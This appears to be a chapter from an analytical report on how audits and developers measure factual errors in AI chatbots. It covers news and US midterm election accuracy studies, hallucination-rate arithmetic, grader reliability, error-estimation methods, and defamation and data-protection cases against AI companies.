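Auditors also differ in how they treat abstentions. The EBU excluded them from its percentages, though there were only 17 refusals among 3,113 questions. Majithia and colleagues report abstentions separately and do not score them for accuracy. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure to debunk. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

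These rules reflect a disagreement about what a chatbot should do. The Open Data Institute argues that no advice is better than bad advice when someone asks about government services. NewsGuard holds that a chatbot that won't discuss a false story leaves the user without a correction. Each position makes sense for the questions that organisation asks, but the same cautious model could do well in one audit and badly in the other.

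The ODI counts a response as an abstention if it points out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering the question. If a chatbot replied only that Ukraine had not bombed the monastery, it could pass NPR's test, but the ODI would record an abstention.

### The reply and the published record

Asking the company for a response can reveal a mistake in the audit or a reasonable objection to its design. Google's and DuckDuckGo's comments gave NPR's readers an argument against generalising from the results. Replies from Meta and Anthropic, which described their efforts to make their chatbots reliable, were less informative. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

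Readers also need enough detail to challenge the auditor. Full Fact publishes its questions, reference answers, and analysis. The EBU's published counts let readers recalculate its percentages with Gemini excluded. NPR published its coding rules, so a reader who agrees with Google about muddled answers can at least see how those answers affected the result.

If auditors publish all their questions, a developer could train its next model on them. The ODI published three sets of its questions and kept a fourth private. If a later model did much better on the public sets than on the private one, that would suggest it had been trained on the public questions.

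### Errors that keep appearing

Several audits, using different methods, found outdated facts in the answers of AI systems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as Pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a Copilot answer that gave NATO 30 members, citing a 2023 article that was correct when the Canadian broadcaster CBC published it. Sweden's entry in 2024 had brought the total to 32. The British consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

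These errors are hard for users to spot because the source is often genuine and was once accurate, so opening the link may reinforce the mistake. A checker also has to look at the article's date and find out whether anything has changed since.

Chatbots also tend to miss regional differences. The rules on free prescriptions, for example, differ between England and the rest of the UK, but Full Fact found that several models gave a single answer to questions of this kind. In the EBU study, ChatGPT said the UK and Europe had recorded only seven human cases of bird flu, but that was the figure for the UK alone. Which? got American information when it asked about travel insurance without saying it was in Britain.

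Wrong attribution is the third common fault. ChatGPT attributed a minister's description of a minerals deal to Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister. Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham and altered a third. NPR cites research at Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims lacked citations, and only a small fraction were fabrications. CitizenQuery-UK cannot measure this fault because it grades an answer's content but not its sources.

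### Where the audits disagree

The EBU concluded that chatbots were still not a reliable way to get news. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots with web search were a "good way for users to start" investigating foreign propaganda. The EBU's and NPR's results were closer than these assessments suggest. About 20 per cent of the answers the EBU checked had a major accuracy problem, and about 25 per cent of those NPR checked failed to debunk a false story. However, NPR's questions were harder and its chatbots were about a year newer.

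The conclusions differ mostly because the organisations compared the chatbots with different things. The EBU measured them against the standards of professional journalism, under which a serious error in one answer out of five is unacceptable. NPR measured them against search engines, which also lead people to false stories. Both conclusions can be correct, because a chatbot can be less reliable than a good newspaper but more reliable than search results.

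The findings on misinformation differ more sharply. Full Fact found that no model repeated the core falsehood in response to its more sensitive civic questions, whereas NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims in January repeated them more than 28 per cent of the time. The most likely explanation is the choice of questions. NewsGuard picks false claims that are spreading in the news, for which reliable corrections may still be scarce. Full Fact asked about subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, on which years of official information and fact-checks are available.

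It is hard to establish whether chatbots are improving. The BBC ran an earlier round of the EBU study on its own, using answers from December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in that round to 37 per cent in the BBC's part of the 2025 test. That drop is too large to be chance, but the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which would have made it easier. It also used free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity instead of paid ones, which may have made it harder. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be chance, given that there were 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

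Repeating the test with the same types of questions and accounts would show the trend more clearly. After the 2025 study, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to Advanced Television's *Study*.

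## Comparing how many errors each kind of check catches

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A checker who spots 60 of the wrong ones has a catch rate of 60 per cent and will report an error rate of 6 per cent. A worse checker, who spots only 30, will report 3 per cent, so the weaker check makes the chatbot look more accurate.

A test of an AI model catches an error only if a question brings it out and the grader then notices it. If a developer's questions bring out 30 per cent of the errors that users will later meet, and its grader recognises 80 per cent of the errors it sees, the overall catch rate is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. A magazine's checker has the whole article to read and only has to recognise the errors in it.

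A developer's catch rate cannot be worked out by subtracting its reported error rate from an auditor's, because both figures are estimates of the errors users get. An editor removes the errors a checker finds, but a developer that measures an error rate and then releases the model releases those errors too. If a developer reports before release that 4 per cent of claims are wrong and an auditor later finds 12 per cent, it does not follow that the developer missed two thirds of the errors. The figures usually differ because the two tests used different questions, units, thresholds of severity, access channels, dates or graders.

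### GPT-5.5 in three tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of 6,000 hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In April 2026 it reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 had answered a record 57 per cent of them correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86 per cent. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define this rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. GPT-5.5's responses to 43 per cent of the questions were not fully correct, and 86 per cent of those were wrong, which is about 37 per cent of all the questions. The other 6 per cent were partly correct answers or abstentions.

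The same arithmetic works for models that Artificial Analysis tested in 2025:

| Model | Right | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Partly right or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers. It answered more questions correctly, which left fewer on which it could hallucinate, and it hallucinated on only a slightly larger share of those. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis can update the questions and the two models ran at different reasoning settings.

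The hallucination rate is still useful to someone with an obscure question, because it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. GPT-5.5 guessed in 86 per cent of such cases, but the share of its answers that were false was less than half that figure. Jackson and colleagues rank models by a different score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which comes to about 20 for GPT-5.5. A model that never answered would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at the test's launch.

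Even the 37 per cent figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and engineering, and the researchers kept only those that were difficult for models from several companies. One question requires the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The stored answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. The models had no search tool and were instructed to answer only if they were confident.

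GPT-5.5 did much better with web search and more practical questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. It rated 89 per cent of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate, specific and complete, so at most 11 per cent had a fault of any kind, including missing details. Both tests used a model called GPT-5.5, so the gap between 11 and 37 per cent reflects differences between the tests.

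In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT that had produced 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3 per cent. These results are not directly comparable with those from Artificial Analysis, because they are for a different model on different prompts and count claims rather than questions. As with OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6, the reductions are relative and the text gives no starting rate.

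"Fewer hallucinated claims" could also mean either fewer wrong claims or a smaller share of claims that were wrong. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter, so they may contain fewer claims overall. If they contained 30 per cent fewer, a 52.5 per cent fall in the number of wrong claims would lower the error rate by only 32 per cent.

In one sample answer from the announcement, a user asks whether some algebra is right. GPT-5.5 Instant says it is, then tests the solution, finds a mistake, and ends with the correct answer. OpenAI presents this as better than the old model's reply, which also noticed a problem but reached the wrong conclusion. A grader who checks only the conclusion will find no error in the new reply, but one who checks every claim will find at least one.

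The good and bad results for these models can all be true. GPT-5.5 could guess on most obscure questions it has to answer from memory, and GPT-5.5 Instant could make half as many mistakes as its predecessor when it can search.

### The 2026 tests of voters' questions

Several groups tested chatbots on questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026 and reported headline failure rates ranging from 0 to 90 per cent.

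A test by *The Washington Post* shows how many rates one set of answers can produce. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe how the newspaper asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. Every voter has a race for the House of Representatives, so every guide should have named a congressional district. But 48 per cent named none, and 22 per cent of the rest named the wrong one. Anyone could derive these figures from the same guides:

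| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| Guides that named no district | 48% |
| Wrong districts, as a share of guides that named one | 22% |
| Wrong districts, as a share of all guides | 11% |
| Guides that failed to give the right district | 59% |
| The "hallucination rate", as AA-Omniscience defines it | 19% |

Wilkins (2026) put "A nearly 48-percent error rate" under the headline of *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, but explained in the article that the chatbots had failed to find a district. Leaving out the district makes a guide less useful, but it is less harmful than telling people to consider candidates they cannot vote for. The distinction also affects the ranking. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named no district.

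The ISD found that 29 per cent of English answers to ordinary voter questions were flawed. About 6 per cent were inaccurate, 6 per cent outdated and 16 per cent incomplete or unclear. De la Fuente and colleagues treat only the first two groups, 12 per cent of the answers, as potentially misleading. That may be too lenient, because under their coding rules an answer was incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. That sounds as serious as being given the wrong date.

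At the other extreme, States United's *AI and Elections* found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February 2026. A few months earlier it had found errors in 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 per cent of Google's. The improvement may well be real, but the two rounds were different tests, since the first covered six states and the second only three.

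Google also changed its product during the second round, and from about 2 February it often showed a bare list of links instead of a written summary, which left graders no claims to check. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, so at most 323 contained any text to grade. Even if these had been independent tests, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.9 per cent, and they weren't independent because the testers kept asking a small set of questions. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor, but States United counted these answers as incomplete, so they didn't affect the error rate.

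The largest of these studies, by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), examined 151,872 answers from seven AI products, covering 63 political races (Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, 13.9 per cent of the October answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, gives a rate of 5.1 per cent for all IFPG's questions, so those about how to vote were evidently much harder than the rest.

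The 90 per cent figure comes from Forum AI's study, published in May, in which experts judged more than 12,500 responses to questions on politics and other news. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, explains that an answer could fail because of a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a factual error rate on election questions of nearly 52 per cent for Grok and nearly 36 per cent for the four chatbots together.

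Counting only statements that the testers considered wrong or out of date narrows the range:

| Study | When | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Autumn 2025 | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | A factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
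| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | An inaccurate or outdated answer | 12% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | The wrong congressional district | 11% of guides |
| IFPG | October 2026 | An inaccurate or outdated answer on how to vote | 13.9% |

The last three rates are surprisingly close, partly by chance, since a guide can name only one wrong district while a long answer about registration can contain several mistakes. The ISD also chose states where voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and warns against treating its results as typical of the country. Readers may read elsewhere that chatbots get voting questions wrong 48 or 90 per cent of the time, but three separate tests found clear errors in roughly one answer in eight.

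Claude also did worse than ChatGPT in these studies. IFPG found Claude wrong or outdated on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. In the ISD's test, 64 per cent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were accurate and complete, against 89 per cent for GPT-5.5. *The Washington Post* found Claude wrong for more than one address in five. Both companies disputed parts of IFPG's findings, according to Bot Mutiny, and ChatGPT got the result it did in the *Post*'s test largely because it said nothing about districts. Still, the ranking held across different questions, which makes it better evidence than any one of these rates.

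Counting answers instead of claims can produce differences as large as any in the table. States United cites a study for *The New York Times* in which between 37 and 56 per cent of Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, made claims that their sources did not support. The Washington University research mentioned earlier found that about one claim in nine was unsupported. If unsupported claims occur at random at that rate, an answer with four claims has a 38 per cent chance of containing at least one, and an answer with seven has a 56 per cent chance, so both findings could be right about the same product.

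How testers access a model also affects the results. The ISD reached five of its six models through an API, so it bypassed any election safeguards that exist only in the apps. Its testers also started every conversation with no history. States United tried to test the effect of history with an account that had browsed election-sceptic websites, but Google gave that account only links. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu quotes researchers who think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

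### How many tests it takes to find a rare error

By the same reasoning as for the one-in-a-thousand error earlier, the chance that a test of 1,000 answers includes a 1-in-10,000 mistake at least once is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 9.5 per cent.

The tester would need about 30,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Most outside audits are also too small. The mistake would have a 21 per cent chance of appearing in the ISD's 2,400 answers and less than a 2 per cent chance in the 180 that NPR and NewsGuard collected. It would appear about 15 times in a sample the size of IFPG's.

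The users of a popular chatbot form a far larger sample. If it gave a hundred million answers a day, this mistake would appear in 10,000 of them, and if one user in a thousand recognised and reported it, the developer would get ten reports on the first day. A rare error that people can recognise is therefore much more likely to be found after release than before, though one they can't recognise may remain hidden however many of them see it.

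The calculation assumes that the mistake turns up at random, but it often doesn't. A chatbot with the wrong registration deadline for one state may fail nearly every time someone asks about that state and never otherwise. A thousand random questions would probably miss this mistake, which a local election official would expose with one. Choosing questions with people who know the subject, as the ISD did with current and former election officials, can therefore catch more mistakes than a much larger test by outsiders.

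### When the grader makes mistakes

A question that brings out an error is no help if the grader marks the answer correct. Two figures describe a grader's reliability. Its sensitivity, or catch rate on the claims it sees, is the share of wrong claims that it flags. Its specificity is the share of correct claims that it leaves alone.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and flags 10 per cent of a model's claims. If *p* is the true share of wrong claims, then

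0.10 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7 per cent. For 1,500 claims the numbers work out like this:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 1,330 | 1,350 |
| Total | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

Nearly half the flags are false alarms, even though the grader wrongly flags only one correct claim in 20. This happens because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. The raw figure of 10 per cent overstates the model's error rate by half, despite the grader missing a fifth of the real errors.

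The same grader can distort comparisons between models. If it flagged 7 per cent of a newer model's claims, the flagged share would have fallen by 30 per cent, but the true error rate would have fallen by 60 per cent, from 6.7 to 2.7 per cent. False alarms stay roughly constant as a model improves, so they hide some of the improvement. A developer's published gains could therefore be too low, provided that the grader makes the same kinds of mistake with both models.

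The correction is only as accurate as the two figures that go into it. The same 10 per cent flag rate implies a true error rate of 9.1 per cent if the specificity is 97 per cent instead of 95, but only 2.8 per cent if it is 92. A tester who doesn't know the specificity to within a couple of percentage points can't estimate the true rate precisely.

To measure how often a grader raises false alarms and how often it misses errors, someone has to recheck a sample of claims with a more reliable method, including claims the grader passed. The ISD did something like this for its leading questions, where an AI model coded the answers. Analysts reviewed about 30 of the answers (5 per cent) and estimated that the model was between 92 and 100 per cent accurate. This suggests that the model did not fail badly, but 30 answers are too few to measure the two rates separately.

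### Estimating the errors that both checks missed

Two imperfect checks of the same large set of answers can provide an estimate of how many errors it contains. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one checker finds 60 errors in a set of answers and another finds 40, with 12 errors on both lists. The second checker's 40 errors serve as a test of the first checker, who found 12 of them, or 30 per cent. If the first checker catches 30 per cent of all errors, the 60 on that list imply a total of

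60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

Together the checkers found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different errors, and both missed about 112 of an estimated 200. The first checker caught an estimated 30 per cent of the errors and the second 20 per cent. Chance can greatly affect an overlap of only 12 errors, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total is wide, running roughly from 120 to 265.

This method assumes that the second checker is no more likely to find an error because the first one found it. In practice, some errors are easier to find than others. Both checkers will tend to notice a wrong year for a famous battle and miss a wrong date in a document they can't obtain. Easy errors increase the overlap between the two lists, which lowers the estimated total. In an extreme case, the answers might contain a further 300 errors that neither checker could recognise. The lists would still have 60 and 40 entries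 with 12 in common, so the estimate would still be 200, but the true total would be 500.

Internal and external checkers of AI probably miss some of the same errors, because many of them rely on the same web. When *The Washington Post* asked ChatGPT for a voter guide for an address in Burke County, Georgia, the chatbot took the wrong congressional district from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. A developer's grader and an outside auditor's grader, each using a search tool, might both find that site and mark the answer correct, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm it.

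The estimate can also be too high. If one checker looked only at numbers and the other mainly at quotations, they would find few of the same errors. Four shared errors instead of 12 would raise the estimate to 600, even if the checkers had together found nearly every error. It therefore helps to have both examine every claim, using different sources of evidence. One might search the web while the other consults official records and calls the people who keep them.

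### A fair head-to-head test

To compare a developer's check with an outside one, a third party could give both teams the same answers from the same system. The system would have to stay unchanged throughout, including the model version, the app's instructions and the pages its search tool returns. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after *The Washington Post* contacted them, and Schaul and Duncan report that Amazon paused the feature entirely. The owner of the website about Georgia also corrected the page. A second team that started a week later would have tested different products, and the web pages available to them would have changed.

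Each team would want its own questions, so the common set should include some from the developer, some from the auditors and a random sample of those asked by users who agree to take part. The organiser would save one answer to each question and divide it into claims. Both teams would grade those claims against the same written standard, without knowing which model had produced them or what the other team had decided. They would record abstentions separately and mark how serious each error was, since finding five misspelt names matters less than finding one wrong drug dose.

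Specialists would next investigate every claim that either team had flagged, to remove false alarms. They would also have to check a random sample of the claims that both teams had passed, because this is the only way to find errors that both teams missed. Suppose the teams found 88 real errors between them, as in the example above, and both passed 5,000 claims. If the specialists checked 500 of these and found 15 errors, there would be about 150 errors in all 5,000. The estimated total would then be 238 errors instead of 200, and the first team's estimated catch rate would fall from 30 to 25 per cent.

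If a test includes only 100 errors, random variation could easily hide the difference between a team that catches 70 per cent of them and one that catches 80 per cent. About 400 errors would usually be enough. If 5 per cent of answers contained an error, the organiser would need to collect roughly 8,000 answers to get that many.

When every team checks the same answers, the organiser can compare how well they grade, but not whether the developer or the auditors are better at choosing questions, which may matter more. To test that, the organiser could give each team the same number of hours with the frozen system and let them ask whatever they liked. The errors would then need weighting by how often real users ask about those subjects, or a team could win by finding errors on subjects that users rarely ask about.

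The closest existing work is Google DeepMind's comparison of AI and human raters, described earlier. Both rated the same sentences, but the people were recruited volunteers, and neither group represented a developer's release tests or a professional auditor. The voter studies can't be used to compare the two kinds of check either, because each team graded only answers it had collected itself.

### Which errors each check is likely to catch

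A developer should be better than an auditor at finding common errors spread over many subjects. It can run tens of thousands of questions cheaply and repeat them whenever it changes the model. Comparing two versions under identical conditions also helps it notice when the new one guesses more often, even if each guess looks plausible. An auditor with 30 questions might get three wrong answers from one version and four from the next, and would learn almost nothing from the difference.

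Outside checks have an advantage when facts change after a model's release. A developer cannot test in February whether its model's answers in October will be correct about who has withdrawn from an election. Schaul and Duncan describe a guide in which Google's AI Mode showed Representative Steny Hoyer facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced in January that he would retire. The developer could test in advance whether the system searches for recent news and gives it priority over older pages. That would catch the general weakness, but someone would still have to check the actual answers in October.

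Outside checkers may also have better local knowledge, though this advantage is smaller because a developer can hire people who have it. The ISD found that the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish, and that every model did worse in Spanish. A developer with the same questions in both languages could have found this before release, but it might not have thought to ask about, for example, the identification rules in Arizona.

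In journalism, an in-house checker is better placed to catch misquotations because they have access to the writer's recordings. An outsider is more likely to catch an error that the writer and the checker share because both trusted the same source, as *Rolling Stone* trusted Jackie. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a recording is the document or web page that the model used. When an answer cites that source openly, an outside auditor can also check the answer against it, so the developer loses much of the advantage that a magazine's checker has.

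Omissions are hard for any checker to catch. An answer can be accurate in every statement and still leave out a step that a voter needs, and a grader who checks only the claims on the page will pass it. To catch the omission, someone has to write down in advance what a complete answer contains. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for every ordinary question in their test, and incomplete or unclear answers were the most common fault they found in English.

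## What each checker gains or loses by finding errors

A magazine that prints a false accusation may lose a lawsuit and its readers' trust, so it has its own reasons to pay for a checker. When a company releases an inaccurate chatbot, much of the harm falls on users, who may never discover that an answer was wrong, and on the people the answer describes. How hard anyone looks for errors depends partly on who is harmed by the errors that are missed, who pays for the time spent checking, and what earns the checker credit.

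| | Who pays for a missed error | Who pays for a delay | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A magazine's checker | The magazine, and anyone the article wrongs | The magazine, if a rival publishes first | An article that needs no correction |
| A political fact-checker | The public, and the outlet if its own verdict is wrong | The public, while the claim spreads | A convincing verdict on a prominent claim |
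| A developer's testers | Users and the people described, and sometimes the developer | The developer, in lost sales | A model that beats the last one and is ready on time |
| An outside auditor of chatbots | Users | Users, and the auditor if the results go out of date | A striking failure rate |

A magazine bears a good part of the loss from both delays and errors, so its editors have to weigh one against the other. A developer bears nearly all the loss from a delay but only part of the loss from an error. At OpenAI's recent pace of about one release a month, an extra month of checking would use up the time between releases.

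### Why publishers pay for checking

*Rolling Stone* paid far more over "A Rape on Campus" than it would have spent calling Jackie's three friends before publication. In 2016 a jury awarded $3 million to Nicole Eramo, a University of Virginia dean who had sued the magazine, its publisher and the writer for defamation. The next year the magazine agreed to pay the fraternity $1.65 million.

Public figures who sue for defamation in the United States have to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, and a publisher can best rebut that charge by showing how carefully it checked the statement.

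A publisher gains from its checker's doubts only if the editors act on them, and checking can also produce evidence against the publisher. For example, the *Rolling Stone* checker's written query about the friend's quotation left a record that the editors knew about the gap.

Defamation law covers only a small share of errors, since nobody can sue a publisher for misstating the year of a law. This partly explains why checkers in a hurry start with statements that disparage somebody. With other errors, a publisher mainly risks its reputation, and readers can't punish a mistake they don't notice. Newspapers rarely corrected the flawed stories in Maier's survey, so the pressure to correct errors that look harmless is evidently weak in print too.

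### Defamation suits against AI companies

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and its summary wrongly included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, in what appears to have been the first lawsuit over a chatbot's defamatory statements. The judge let the case go ahead in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024) but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination*, 2025).

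The grounds for the decision included the journalist's admission that he didn't believe the answer and ChatGPT's warning to users that it could be inaccurate, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the judge also found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact.

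The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the defamation case against OpenAI was too weak to settle much, but he points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, nobody has much reason to bring another. The judge also gave weight to whether OpenAI had followed the industry's standard practices. If other courts agree, a developer could protect itself by warning its users and doing roughly what its rivals do, which costs much less than finding the errors. A magazine couldn't expect the same protection from a notice on its cover saying that some articles may be false.

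The activist Robby Starbuck has got further. He first sued Meta, which settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. In October he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google replied that he had deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

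In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone, because at that stage a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether the claim could conceivably succeed. Walters passed the equivalent stage in Georgia and lost sixteen months later.

The most important difference between the two cases may be what each company knew. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. Adams reasoned that the letters may have reached people who could have fixed the problem and did nothing, which would be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck will have to prove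 that the particular people responsible knew. The judge had not seen what the letters said.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people and had been engineered to damage his reputation. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant falsehood. The judge would not rule out the statements before the two sides exchanged evidence. But a chatbot can easily make up a precise figure about its own use, so Google's records would be a far better source.

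If courts treat complaints as the ruling in Walters v. OpenAI suggests they might, a developer will have good reason to answer them but less reason to test more before release. A developer that finds 5 per cent of claims wrong in a test still doesn't know which statements about which people are false, and Walters lost despite arguing that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hallucinate.

Private plaintiffs don't usually have to prove malice, so they may put more pressure on developers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, lost customers who had read in Google's search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, though no such lawsuit existed. The company tried Google's correction tools without success before it sued, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

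One of the cancelled contracts was worth $150,000. Wolf River estimated its 2024 damages at $24.7 million and later put the total at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a legal blog post, calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge, ruling only on where the case belongs, sent it back to a Minnesota state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court.

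Other plaintiffs have had mixed results. James Keene, an author who says he worked as an FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews repeatedly described him as serving a life sentence, and that false statements continued long after he complained. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued after an AI summary allegedly called him a sex offender, and dropped the suit in August.

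A court in Munich went furthest, holding that Google's AI Overviews were Google's own words (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Search engines usually have some protection because they point to other people's pages, but the ruling puts Google in much the same position as a magazine. The Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to fraudulent schemes, and Google left the claims up after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter (ASIS International, 2026). Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

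### Data-protection complaints in Europe

European data-protection law covers errors that would never support a defamation suit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and regulators can fine them up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they don't. Noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator in 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. In 2025 it complained to the Norwegian regulator that ChatGPT had falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had murdered two of his children.

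Noyb doesn't have to show that anyone believed these statements or that OpenAI acted maliciously. It argues that a disclaimer does not excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. Both filings are accusations that a regulator has to assess. If regulators accept noyb's reading of the law, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent even trivial false statements about people.

Defamation and data-protection law offer little help to someone given the wrong tax rate or registration deadline, although audits regularly find such errors. A developer whose system makes many of them mainly risks losing customers. Even that risk can be a poor deterrent when customers choose by benchmark scores, because scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing.

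### What outsiders gain from finding errors

A political fact-checker loses almost nothing by overlooking a false claim, since nobody expects it to check everything. It loses more by publishing a wrong verdict, because its reasoning is public and the politician has every reason to attack it. The main reward for finding an error is a story people want to read, and an outlet that only confirmed accurate statements would have little to publish.

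Fact-checkers may also deter people from making errors in the first place. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, tested this during the 2012 election campaign on 1,169 state legislators in nine US states where PolitiFact operated. They randomly divided the legislators into three groups. One group received letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. Another received letters that mentioned only a study of the accuracy of political statements, and the third received no letters.

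The researchers then looked for negative PolitiFact ratings and for news reports that questioned a legislator's accuracy. Legislators who had received warnings were criticized in these ways less than half as often as the others. But under 3 per cent of the legislators in any group were criticized, so the result depends on a few dozen people at most. The count would also fall if legislators became vaguer, because fact-checkers can't rate a statement that makes no definite claim. Still, the study is good evidence that a visible threat of checking can change what people say.

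A company that runs a chatbot can worry about its reputation, as OpenAI and Amazon seemed to when *The Washington Post* asked about their voter guides. But to prevent errors, as Nyhan and Reifler's letters to legislators seem to have done, the prospect of an audit would have to influence a developer before anyone had found a mistake. Their result makes that plausible, though a developer can't stop a model from making false statements simply by deciding to, the way a legislator can stop making them.

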